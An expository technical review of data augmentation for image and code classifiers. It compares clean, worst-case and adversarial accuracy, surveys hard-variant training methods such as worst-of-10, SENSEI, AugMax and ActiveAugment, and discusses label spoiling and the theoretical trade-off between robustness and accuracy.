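# Clean accuracy and robustness when choosing augmented training data for neural networks

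## How the two accuracies are measured and compared

Data augmentation creates additional training examples for a neural network by altering existing ones. Each example is paired with a label, such as the name of the object in a photograph or the task a computer program solves. Labelling takes a lot of work. *Boosting Source Code Learning with Text-Oriented Data Augmentation* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of 600 working hours to annotate four libraries of code. An altered copy of a labelled example takes almost no work because the old label still applies.

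An alteration to an input is label-preserving if the correct answer stays the same. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a ten-degree rotation, even though almost every pixel value changes. A program still computes the same thing after the variable `total` is renamed `amount` throughout, even though the text that reaches the network changes. Whether an alteration preserves the label depends on both the alteration and the task. Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9. Swapping two lines of a program may leave its purpose recognisable, which is enough if the label names that purpose, but if the label records whether the program has a bug, the swap may change the correct label by introducing one. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the text edits they apply to code, but they still found the edits useful.

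Augmentation may improve a network's accuracy on ordinary new examples, on examples that have been rotated, renamed or otherwise altered, or on both. These are different abilities, so they need different tests.

### The measures

The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on one example, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. The tests below count right and wrong answers instead of using the loss.

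Suppose there are *n* test examples. Write *x* for an example, *y* for its correct answer and *f(x)* for the model's answer. The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false. Clean accuracy is the share of original, unaltered test examples that the model gets right:

$$\text{clean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

For transformed accuracy, the tester fixes a set *T* of alterations, picks one at random for each test example, and counts again:

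$$\text{transformed} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(t_i(x_i)) = y_i], \quad t_i \text{ drawn at random from } T$$

*GenCode* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests code models on one random rewriting of each program. Some tests average over the whole set of changes instead of drawing one at random. For example, *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) applies 19 kinds of corruption to every test image, at five strengths each, and reports the average accuracy.

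Worst-case accuracy is much stricter. An example counts only if the model gets it right under every alteration in the set:

$$\text{worst-case} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(t(x_i)) = y_i \text{ for every } t \in T]$$

Clean, transformed and worst-case accuracy can differ widely for the same model. If a model gets 95 of 100 unaltered test images right, its clean accuracy is 95%. Assume that it makes 10 errors under each of three alterations, always on different images, and that the 5 images it originally got wrong are among these 30. Its transformed accuracy, measured with a randomly chosen alteration, is 90%. Its worst-case accuracy is only 70%, because it gets 30 images wrong under at least one alteration. If the errors had been on the same 10 images under all three alterations, worst-case accuracy would also have been 90%. In general, worst-case accuracy can fall between 100%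 minus the sum of the error rates and 100% minus the largest single error rate.

Real models show wider gaps because real sets of alterations are larger. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested image classifiers under rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width and height. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinarily trained model scored 92.62% on unaltered images and 60.93% under one random rotation and shift. The worst-case test tried a grid of 775 combinations on each image, and the model classified 2.80% of the images correctly under all of them. A worst-case figure therefore means little unless one knows which alterations it covers. Searching the same set more finely matters less, at least past a certain point. In *Invariance-inducing regularization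 using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered the scores only slightly.

Trying everything works for rotations, which have few settings. It does not work for tiny independent changes to every pixel, where the possibilities are effectively endless. There the tester runs an attack, meaning a search for the small change most likely to cause an error, and scores the model on whatever the attack finds:

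$$\text{adversarial} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i^{*}) = y_i], \quad x_i^{*} = \text{the attack's altered version of } x_i$$

The usual attack on images repeatedly nudges the pixels in whichever direction raises the loss, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Adversarial training uses an attack like this during training and has the model learn from the altered images.

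Measured adversarial accuracy is always an upper limit on the true figure, because an attack can miss errors, and weaker attacks tend to miss more. When Engstrom and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 model by following the loss uphill through the space of rotations and shifts, it still scored 62.69%. Keeping the worst of ten random tries per image lowered the score to 20.13%, and searching the full grid lowered it to 2.80%. The choice of attack can also change which training method scores higher. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty adversarial training methods under identical settings. On CIFAR-10, a method called LIET scored higher than a slower standard method under a ten-step attack (56.69% to 55.05%) but lower under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks (49.99% to 50.49%).

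Work on code models often reports the attack success rate instead, where lower is better:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{examples right at first and wrong after the attack}}{\text{examples right at first}}$$

Dong and colleagues attack code models by renaming variables until the prediction changes. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that an attack makes wrong, so it leaves out everything the model got wrong to begin with. If the three alterations in the 100-image example count as the attack, 25 of the 95 images that the model first got right can be made wrong, for an attack success rate of 26.3%. A second model that gets 80 images right unaltered and 60 after the attack has a rate of 20 out of 80, or 25%, which looks better even though the model gets fewer images right in both conditions. Multiplying clean accuracy by one minus the attack success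 rate gives the accuracy under attack, which removes this effect.

The same issue affects some measures of robustness to random disturbance, where it can change which model looks more robust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, report how often correctly classified images stay correct under random noise. On CIFAR-10, a model with ordinary training had 94.85% clean accuracy and stayed correct 97.64% of the time under light noise, but scored 0.0% under AutoAttack. A model with adversarial training had 83.83% clean accuracy, stayed correct 99.63% of the time, and scored 46.34% under AutoAttack. By the benchmark's measure, adversarial training improved robustness to light noise. Multiplying by clean accuracy counts images that were wrong at the start as errors, and puts the ordinary model ahead, at 92.6% against 83.5%. With noise four times as strong, the adversarially trained model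 is better by either measure (79.5% against 44.6% after multiplying). Zhang and colleagues leave out the initially misclassified images because keeping a wrong answer isn't robustness. That seems right, but counting those images as errors would address the concern equally well, and the measure would then cover all images, as clean accuracy does.

### Three decisions about the training data

An augmentation method usually combines separate decisions, and a gain may come from any of them, though papers tend to present the method as one thing.

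Researchers must choose which alterations to allow. In *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020) score their models by worst-case accuracy. They allow six alterations for images: rotation up to 30 degrees either way, shifts up to 10%, slight shearing, zoom between 0.9 and 1.1, and limited changes of brightness and contrast. For programs, the *GenCode* researchers allow 18 rewritings that keep the program working and five text edits that may break it. The choice of alterations largely determines how hard and how diverse the augmented data are. Hardness is how much an alteration lowers the performance of a model that has not trained on it. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 model that Engstrom and colleagues tested, random shifts lowered accuracy by 4 points and random rotations by 17, so rotations were harder. Diversity is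 how many different alterations, places and strengths the data contain. Data can have either property without the other. For example, applying the same severe rotation to every image makes the data hard but not diverse.

Training cannot use all 775 combinations of rotation and shift for every photograph on every pass, so it needs a rule for choosing a variant of each one. The simplest rule picks one at random. A loss-based rule tries several and keeps the one with the highest loss under the current model. If three rotations of a photograph have losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 2.1, the random rule is equally likely to pick any of them, while the loss-based rule always picks the one with a loss of 2.1. Engstrom and colleagues draw ten variants per image and keep the worst, which makes training take roughly six times as long. Random augmentation is the same procedure with a single draw.

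The remaining decision is which examples to augment, or to include in the training data at all. In one version of their method, Gao and colleagues stop altering an image once the model reliably handles it and its variants, and resume if the model starts to fail on it. *GenCode* pools the variants of all programs, ranks them by loss, and keeps as many as there were original programs. A difficult program can therefore supply several training examples and an easy one none, so the method selects variants and examples in a single step.

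A selection rule is the procedure for choosing variants and examples. If a method introduces both a new selection rule and a wider set of alterations, comparing it with an old method does not show which change helped. The amount of training also matters, so Dong and colleagues keep the number of training examples per pass equal across methods.

### Joint gains, trade-offs and rankings

Judging whether augmentation helped requires a baseline, which is the same kind of model trained on the same original data without the change being tested. A joint gain is a rise over that baseline in both clean accuracy and the robustness measure, while a trade-off raises one and lowers the other. Engstrom and colleagues found one joint gain and one trade-off on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, using the same set of rotations and shifts. All figures are percentages.

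| Training | Clean | Transformed | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.96 | 63.39 | 31.42 |
| One random rotation and shift | 65.96 | 68.60 | 32.90 |
| Worst of ten random tries | 76.14 | 73.19 | 52.76 |

Random augmentation was a poor trade-off, since it gave up 10 points of clean accuracy for about 5 points of transformed accuracy and 1.5 of worst-case accuracy. Training on the worst of ten was a joint gain, but clean accuracy rose by only 0.18 points. Engstrom and colleagues give one figure per model with no spread over repeated runs, so "no loss of clean accuracy" is a safer reading than "a rise". On CIFAR-10, training on the worst of ten was a trade-off, as clean accuracy fell from 92.62% to 91.34% while worst-case accuracy rose from 2.80% to 69.17%. A method that produces a joint gain on one dataset may therefore produce a trade-off on another.

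The ImageNet baseline already includes random cropping, which is itself a form of augmentation. Without the crops, clean accuracy was 70.81% and worst-case accuracy was 16.52%, so cropping improved both even without rotation augmentation.

Two training rules can rank differently on clean and worst-case accuracy without there being a trade-off between the two measures. Engstrom and colleagues also tested the two rules from the table on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where the baseline had 99.31% clean accuracy and 26.02% worst-case accuracy. Random augmentation had slightly higher clean accuracy than training on the worst of ten (99.53% against 99.48%), but lower worst-case accuracy (95.79% against 97.32%). Both rules beat the baseline on both measures, although someone who compared only the two rules might conclude that robustness lowers clean accuracy. The difference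 in clean accuracy between the rules is also only 5 digits in a test set of 10,000, which is less than the sampling error in either figure.

Differences of that size can also easily disappear from one training run to the next. Pan and Yao trained each of their methods three times on CIFAR-10, and the standard deviation of clean accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 8.82 points across methods.

A single score for original and altered test images together can rise even if accuracy on one of the two groups stays the same or falls. *ActiveAugment* (2026), which presents a rule for choosing alterations during training, also scores the original images separately. It concludes that the gain on its overall test set reflects better handling of altered images and not just better clean accuracy.

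With more than two methods, a picture helps. Here are four invented ones, with A as the baseline.

```
worst-case accuracy
 85 |  C
    |
 80 |              B
 78 |          D
    |
    |
 70 |                  A
    +--+---+---+---+---+--
      91  92  93  94  95   clean accuracy
```

B beats D on both measures, so nobody choosing among these four has a reason to pick D. A, B and C make up the Pareto front, the set of methods that no other method beats on both measures. Which of them to pick depends on how serious an error is in each situation. Going from A to B lowers clean accuracy by 1 point and raises worst-case accuracy by 10, while going from B to C lowers clean accuracy by 3 points and raises worst-case accuracy by 5.

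A Pareto front always slopes downwards, because if one point were above and to the right of another, the lower one would not be on the front. The slope is therefore no evidence that greater robustness must reduce clean accuracy. It means only that no method tested so far beats all the others on both, and a fifth method at 96 and 86 would replace the whole front with a single point. Fronts can also use other axes. Pan and Yao plot accuracy under AutoAttack against training time, so a method with poor clean accuracy can still be on their fronts.

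### Three views of what to expect

Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes is normal. Some hold that hard variants raise both accuracies, because a model that learns to classify correctly the variants it currently gets wrong relies on features that also help on ordinary examples. Others hold that robustness lowers clean accuracy, because small alterations destroy some of the cues that help on ordinary examples, and a robust model has to do without them. A third group agrees that clean accuracy falls but attributes the loss to too little data. They argue that resisting alterations is harder to learn than classifying ordinary examples, so the loss should shrink as the training set grows.

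## The view that harder variants raise both accuracies

When a network already classifies a training example correctly and confidently, the loss is close to zero and training on the example barely changes the network. Random augmentation produces many such examples, especially late in training, when most small rotations and shifts no longer cause errors. Researchers who favour hard variants would instead train on alterations that still cause errors. They expect worst-case accuracy to rise because the network trains directly on the errors that lower it, and clean accuracy to rise too, or at least not to fall.

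### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the network weights, written θ, that give the lowest average loss. Training on hard variants puts a search for the worst alteration inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{t \in T} L(\theta, t(x), y)\Big]$$

Here *L* is the loss, *T* is the set of allowed alterations, and 𝔼 is the average over training examples. For each example, the inner part finds the alteration *t* with the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Gao and colleagues took this objective from work on adversarial training and applied it to everyday alterations such as rotation and changes in brightness.

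Finding the variant with the highest loss exactly takes too long, and gradient ascent is unreliable for rotations and shifts because the loss has many local maxima, often low ones. Engstrom and colleagues therefore use the worst of ten random draws (worst-of-10). *MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2020) does the same with *m* copies from any random augmentation. Training computes the loss for every copy but updates the weights using only the worst one.

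Gong and colleagues also derive a reason why this should help on ordinary examples. Suppose the alteration adds small random noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel. The loss on a noisy copy is then roughly the loss on the original plus the slope of the loss times the noise. If training averages over the copies, the slope term cancels, since the noise points uphill as often as downhill. If training takes the worst copy, the slope term stays:

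$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le m} L(x_i')\Big] = L(x) + c_{m,\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\| + O(\sigma^2)$$

The middle term is the steepness of the loss around *x*, multiplied by a constant that grows with the number of copies. The constant is zero for one copy, about 1.03σ for four and about 1.54σ for ten. Training on the worst copy therefore penalises networks whose loss changes sharply when the input changes slightly. Gong and colleagues expect this to reduce overfitting, where a network fits its training examples well but does worse on new ones. The derivation holds only for small noise, so it does not cover changes as large as a 30-degree rotation.

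Their experiments show gains in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, they started from an augmentation that blanks out a random square of each image. Keeping the worst of four copies raised clean accuracy from 73.64% to 75.26% on one network, and keeping the worst of ten raised it from 81.59% to 82.48% on a larger one. These are averages of five runs with standard deviations of about 0.2, so the gains are larger than the variation between runs. On ImageNet the gain was smaller, from 78.6% to 78.9% on a standard network, and it came from further training of a finished model. Gong and colleagues also found a gain in robustness, but on separate networks trained on noisy images. They counted the images for which they could guarantee a correct answer under any change up to a given size. At the smallest size, 74% of CIFAR-10 images passed, against 60% with ordinary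 noise augmentation.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* proves that the same model can be optimal for both accuracy and spatial robustness. Suppose the correct label does not depend on which slightly rotated version of an image is shown. The best prediction is then the same for every version, and a model that always makes it does as well as possible both in the worst case and on ordinary images. A model that minimises the worst-case loss therefore also minimises the ordinary loss. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent such a model. If the dataset also naturally contains all the versions, a model that minimises the ordinary loss must also be robust.

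The paper tests this on SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs, which naturally appear at various tilts. Averaged over five runs, ordinary training gave 95.48% clean and 18.85% worst-case accuracy, while worst-of-10 training gave 96.03% and 90.35%. Adding a penalty on differences between the predictions for an image and its worst variant raised these to 96.53% and 92.55%. On CIFAR-10, whose animals and vehicles are mostly upright, worst-of-10 training raised worst-case accuracy from 9.52% to 71.17% but lowered clean accuracy slightly, from 92.11% to 91.76%. Slightly rotating an image of a frog doesn't change its label, so the assumption about labels should hold for CIFAR-10 too. The small loss in clean accuracy probably comes from something the proof doesn't account for, such as the limited training set.

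The results for hard variants look better when compared with random augmentation instead of ordinary training. Engstrom and colleagues compared worst-of-10 with random augmentation on three datasets and the invariance paper did so on two, always with the same allowed rotations and shifts for both methods. Worst-of-10 had higher worst-case accuracy in all five comparisons and higher clean accuracy in four. On SVHN, for example, random augmentation lowered clean accuracy to 93.97%. The exception was MNIST, where worst-of-10 got five fewer clean test images right. Someone who has already decided to augment with rotations has good reason to pick the hard ones.

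### SENSEI

Worst-of-10 carries no information about an image from one pass to the next. In 2020 Gao and colleagues proposed SENSEI, which keeps this information by using a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly recombines and alters its best candidates. In the first pass, SENSEI trains on the original images and creates a random starting population of alterations for each one. It represents each alteration as a vector of numbers, such as (rotate by 1 degree, shift by 2 pixels, shear by −0.15). From the second pass on, it handles each image as follows.

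1. It produces new vectors, ten per image in the main experiments. Mutation changes one randomly chosen number in an existing vector. Crossover joins the beginning of one vector to the end of another, so (1, 2, −0.15) and (−1, −3, 0.1) can produce (1, −3, 0.1).
2. It discards any vector outside the allowed ranges and applies the others to the original image.
3. It computes the loss of each result under the current network. This loss is the vector's fitness.
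4. The variant with the highest loss replaces the image for this pass, and the fittest vectors become the parents for the next one.

The weights change only gradually, so an alteration that was hard on one pass is a good starting point for the search on the next. SENSEI can therefore get closer to the worst variant over many passes while testing no more variants per pass than worst-of-10. In Gao and colleagues' training curves, the two methods find variants with similar losses at first, and SENSEI then finds variants with higher losses. SENSEI's training time is also similar to that of worst-of-10 (18.8 minutes against 18.4 on traffic signs, and 158 against 192 on CIFAR-10). Testing more variants per pass helps, but the gains shrink. On one traffic-sign network, worst-case accuracy was 83.2% with a population of 3, 88.7% with 10 and 89.4% with 30, and 30 took nearly three times as long as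 10.

SENSEI-SA, the version that skips images the network already handles robustly, leaves an image unaltered as long as the loss on it and its variants stays below 0.001. This cut training time by 25% on average and lowered worst-case accuracy by 0.6 to 2.1 points, depending on the dataset. It did not cut training time on a set of face photographs labelled with age and gender, because few images met the condition. A looser condition, which skipped an image once the network classified all its tested variants correctly, gave 49.35% worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.40% for the loss condition. Correct answers on a handful of variants are therefore weak evidence that the network will classify the others correctly.

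Gao and colleagues tested 15 networks on five datasets: traffic signs, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, SVHN and the face photographs. They used either all six of their alterations or only rotation, shift and shear. They left the faces out of the six-alteration test because colour changes affect faces too strongly. The table gives average worst-case accuracy in percent.

| Training | Three alterations (15 networks) | Six alterations (13 networks) |
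|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 4.84 | 0.51 |
| Random | 65.75 | 43.76 |
| Worst-of-10 | 75.33 | 59.38 |
| SENSEI | 79.89 | 65.99 |

The methods rank in the same order for every network in both tests. SENSEI's lead over worst-of-10 ranges from 1.7 to 7.7 points with three alterations and from 1.6 to 11.9 points with six. A larger lead with six alterations makes sense because ten random draws cover less of a larger space.

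The evidence on clean accuracy is weaker. The next table compares SENSEI to training without augmentation and to mixup, which trains on blends of two images, with labels blended to match, and does not search for hard variants. The last two columns give worst-case accuracy under three alterations for SENSEI and for retraining, discussed below.

| Dataset | Clean, no augmentation | Clean, mixup | Clean, SENSEI | Worst-case, retraining | Worst-case, SENSEI |
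|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 96.65 | 97.24 | 97.43 | 78.26 | 88.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.77 | 92.95 | 89.53 | 68.24 | 79.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.98 | 92.45 | 90.93 | 43.72 | 70.70 |
| Faces | 85.40 | 89.51 | 88.30 | 70.21 | 81.75 |
| SVHN | 93.40 | 95.94 | 94.60 | 68.30 | 80.20 |

SENSEI raised clean accuracy on four of the five datasets, but the baseline had no augmentation, and almost any sensible augmentation improves on that. Random cropping alone raised the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 90.34% to 92.62%, a gain of 2.28 points, compared with SENSEI's 2.95 on the same dataset. Mixup had higher clean accuracy than SENSEI on every dataset except traffic signs, although its worst-case accuracy was about as poor as with no augmentation. The table therefore shows that SENSEI can improve robustness and still have higher clean accuracy than a plain network,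 but not that the harder variants caused the clean gain. Showing that would require the clean accuracy of the randomly augmented networks, which Gao and colleagues don't report.

Fashion-MNIST shows a clear trade-off, with a loss of 3.24 points. This may be because its pictures show clothes upright and centred, so the test set contains nothing like the tilted variants and learning them doesn't improve accuracy on it.

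To compare SENSEI with retraining, Gao and colleagues trained a network normally, then searched for variants that it got wrong, testing as many per image as SENSEI tests over a whole training run. They added the highest-loss variant of each image to the training set and continued training for five more passes. SENSEI's worst-case accuracy was 10 to 27 points higher. The researchers attribute the gap to SENSEI replacing its variants as the network improves, whereas retraining uses the same ones on every pass. But SENSEI also trains on altered images for nearly the whole run, compared with five passes for retraining, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fresh variants from the effect of longer training on altered images.

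### AugMax and ActiveAugment

SENSEI's search controls everything about an alteration, whereas *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) chooses most of it at random. AugMax builds on AugMix, an earlier method that applies several randomly chosen chains of alterations to an image and blends the results with the original in random proportions. AugMax keeps the alterations and their strengths random but sets the proportions with a short search that increases the loss. Wang and colleagues test it on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog.

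AugMax raised both accuracies over a baseline of flips and shifts with each of three networks on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100. The largest network went from 95.60% to 96.39% on clean CIFAR-10 images and from 71.70% to 92.11% on corrupted ones. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 69.83% to 67.62% while accuracy on corrupted images rose from 30.91% to 35.01%. Most of the gain on corrupted images comes from AugMix, which reached 89.08% with the largest CIFAR-10 network. AugMax also adds a new kind of normalisation layer to the network. When AugMix used that layer too, on a different network, AugMax's hard proportions added about one point on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (90.67% against 89.74%).

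*ActiveAugment*, from August 2026, replaces the loss with a score borrowed from active learning, a field that studies which unlabelled examples are most worth labelling. For each image in a small batch, the method draws a strength level at random and applies six alterations: flip, rotation, noise, blur, brightness and contrast. It scores each result and keeps the alteration with the highest score:

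$$s_{ik} = \frac{d_{ik}}{\bar d_k}\, u_{ik}$$

For image *i* and alteration *k*, *u* is the network's uncertainty about the altered image, the feature shift *d* is how far the alteration moves the image in the network's internal representation, and $\bar d_k$ is the average shift from alteration *k* across the batch. Suppose rotation shifts an image by 0.30, against a batch average of 0.20, and the uncertainty is 0.4. The score is (0.30 / 0.20) × 0.4 = 0.6. If noise shifts the same image by 0.50, against a batch average of 0.50, and the uncertainty is 0.5, the score is 0.5. The method picks rotation because this image is unusually sensitive to it. The network then trains on both the original and the chosen variant, with an extra loss term that pulls images of the same class together in the internal representation.

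*ActiveAugment* tries eight ways of computing the uncertainty. Three use the predicted probabilities: entropy scoring measures how evenly they spread over the classes, least-confident scoring how low the highest one is, and margin scoring how close the top two are. BALD runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the runs disagree. BADGE uses the size and direction of the weight change that an example would cause. Coreset, TypiClust and BAL compare a candidate's position with those of other images in the batch. BADGE, margin, entropy and Coreset scored best, while BAL, least-confident and TypiClust scored worst and tended to choose blur, which hardly changes the network's representation. The gap between least-confident and entropy scoring is odd, since a prediction with a low top probability usually also has high entropy.

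The paper compares *ActiveAugment* with no augmentation and with three standard augmentation methods, training on 10 to 800 images from each of eight datasets, four of everyday images and four medical. It reports F1, a score that combines the share of a class's images the model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. On a test set that pools original images with all their altered versions, *ActiveAugment* matched or beat every other method, by a small margin that shrank as the training set grew. It also matched or beat the others on a kind of alteration left out of training, but the gains were smaller. On the original images alone, augmentation of any kind brought no gain on MNIST or on STL-10, another set of everyday photographs. Augmentation helped on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where *ActiveAugment* was about level with the standard methods. It did best on the medical images,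 where it was consistently among the top methods.

Each clean test set has only 100 images, so one image changes accuracy by about a percentage point, and small differences in clean accuracy mean little. The other methods also trained without the extra loss term, which might explain some of *ActiveAugment*'s lead. Its theoretical argument supports only the claim about accuracy on altered images. The argument uses a bound in which the error on altered images is at most the clean error, plus a measure of the distance between altered and original images in the network's representation, plus a constant. Reducing that distance lowers the bound but gives no reason for the clean error to fall.

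### When a high loss means a spoiled label

A variant can have a high loss because the network has not learned to handle it yet, or because the alteration has removed whatever justified the label. The network learns something useful in the first case and something false in the second, so a high loss alone is not enough to identify a useful variant. Suzuki (2022) points out in *TeachAugment* that a search for the highest loss can succeed by blacking out the image or turning it into noise.

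Searching for hard variants trains the network on mislabeled examples much more often than random augmentation does. Suppose an alteration makes the label wrong in 2% of cases, and mislabeled variants always have the highest loss. Random augmentation then trains on a mislabeled variant 2% of the time. Worst-of-10 does so whenever at least one of its ten draws is mislabeled, which happens 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, of the time. The assumption about losses becomes more realistic as training goes on, because the network learns the correctly labeled variants and the mislabeled ones make up more of those that still have high loss.

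In *Circumventing Outliers of AutoAugment with Knowledge Distillation*, Wei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) trained an ImageNet network with increasingly strong alterations. Even without a search for hard variants, accuracy on unaltered images first rose and then fell, and at the strongest setting it was below the baseline without these alterations. One explanation is that strong alterations spoil labels. In their example, shifting a photograph upward removes a bee near the top edge and leaves the label "bee" on a picture of a background. The fall could also mean that the network was too small to learn so much variety. A result in *MaxUp* seems to fit this second explanation. Going from 4 copies to 20 lowered the smaller CIFAR-100 network's accuracy from 75.26% to 74.37%, but the larger network did about as well with 20 copies as with 10, whereas spoiled labels should have hurt both.

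Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, give some idea of how lasting the damage could be by studying data with labels that are wrong from the start. One part of their bound on the distance from the best achievable loss shrinks with more training steps, but another, proportional to the share of wrong labels, does not. The result is only suggestive here because it assumes a convex loss, where every local minimum is a global minimum, and neural networks don't satisfy that assumption.

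Most of the methods above deal with the problem by limiting the alterations. Engstrom et al. and Gao et al. cap the rotations and shifts. SENSEI always alters the original image, because small changes to an already altered one could add up over many passes until the picture was unrecognisable. In AugMax, the search sets only the blending proportions, and half of the classification loss comes from the original image. When Wang et al. let the search control the strengths of the alterations as well, both accuracies fell well below those of ordinary training. *MaxUp* uses few copies, and when its ImageNet version pastes in a patch from another photograph, it gives that photograph's label a share equal to the fraction of the image the patch covers.

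A fixed limit can't suit every image, since a 10% shift leaves a bee in the middle of the picture in view but may remove one at the edge. *Difficulty-Aware Sample Allocation for Adaptive Data Augmentation in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) varies the strength by image, from a minimum for the easiest to a maximum for the hardest. This could backfire if an image is hard because its content is barely visible, since that image would get the strongest alteration. The method is for segmentation, where the danger is smaller because the label marks the class of every pixel and shifts or rotates with the image.

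Suzuki uses a second network, the teacher, to check each variant. The teacher is either a network trained in advance or a running average of the one in training. The search maximises the difference between the two losses:

$$L(\text{network in training}) - L(\text{teacher})$$

Suppose a rotated image has a loss of 2.1 for the network in training and 0.3 for the teacher, and a blacked-out image has losses of 4.0 and 3.9. A plain loss rule picks the blacked-out image. Suzuki's rule subtracts the teacher's loss from the network's, so it scores the rotated image 1.8 and the blacked-out image 0.1, and picks the rotated one. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the error rate from a baseline of 18.4% to 17.4%, but only with a change to how the search computes its loss. Without that change, the error rate rose to 18.7%. If the teacher fails on a legitimate but difficult variant, the rule also excludes the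 kind of example that hard-variant training is meant to use.

Wei and colleagues keep the strong alterations and correct the label instead. Their network learns from both the original label and the probabilities that a teacher assigns to the altered image, which should be spread over several classes when the image is unclear. This raised the clean ImageNet accuracy of a large network from 84.9% to 85.5%. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023) also warns that reusing the original label adds noise and can lower accuracy. It found that adjusting the labels of augmented images gave adversarial training a better balance between clean and adversarial accuracy.

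A version of this problem also arises in training without labels. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) applies the highest-loss rule to a network that learns to match different altered views of the same photograph. The method compares every pair among several views and trains on the pair that matches worst. A pair can match badly because it is challenging, or because the views show different things, such as a dog in one and only grass in the other.

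*ActiveAugment* has no check of this kind. It assumes that a person has already restricted the alterations to those that suit the task. Its score could favour spoiled images, since an unrecognisable picture tends to produce both high uncertainty and a large feature shift. The paper mentions that flips can change the label in digit recognition, yet it flips MNIST digits. Flips also became the most frequent choice across its everyday-image datasets. The best scoring rules reached near-perfect F1 on flipped digits, but this doesn't show whether flipping spoiled any labels, because the test, like the training, gives a flipped digit its original label. A network that has learned to call a mirrored 2 a "2" is marked correct, even if a person would read it as a 5. Such damage could show up only on the original digits, and *ActiveAugment* tests on 100 of those.

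## The view that robustness costs clean accuracy

In the experiments so far, training on hard rotations has reduced clean accuracy only slightly, and on SVHN it raised it. Robustness to attacks that slightly change every pixel comes with larger losses. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 published robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. On average, the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For robustness to a weaker kind of attack on CIFAR-10, the gap was 3.5 points. No robust network beat its ordinary counterpart by more than 0.4 points.

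About half of these comparisons use a related design, because Bunzel found no published figure for the same design. With only exact matches, the losses are 7.9, 14.0 and 8.5 points. Some of the robust networks also trained on extra data, which probably makes the losses look smaller.

### A problem where the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, *x*₁, agrees with the label with probability *p*. Each of *d* weak features is mostly noise, with an average that leans towards the label by a small amount η:

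$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

Suppose *p* = 0.95, *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise by a factor of 100, so the average is 0.03 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only when the noise goes more than three standard deviations against the label, so a classifier that uses this average is right 99.87% of the time.

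Now suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is tiny compared with the noise in each weak feature, which has a standard deviation of 1. But if the attacker moves all the weak features towards the wrong label, their average becomes −0.03 times the label, still give or take 0.01. The classifier is then right 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

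| Classifier | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

A cleverer combination of the features does not escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has adversarial accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% adversarial accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. The factor of 19 arises because the classifier cannot tell two groups of examples apart. When the attacker alters an example labelled +1, its weak features look exactly like those of an example labelled −1, while its strong feature is +1 in 95% of cases. Unaltered examples labelled −1 have the same combination in 5% of cases. If the classifier outputs +1 for this combination, it classifies the altered examples correctly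 and the unaltered ones incorrectly. The combination is 19 times as common among the altered examples, so each point of clean accuracy given up allows at most 19 points of adversarial accuracy.

The bound applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the data distribution, so more training data would not help. The argument therefore differs from the finite-data explanation in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020).

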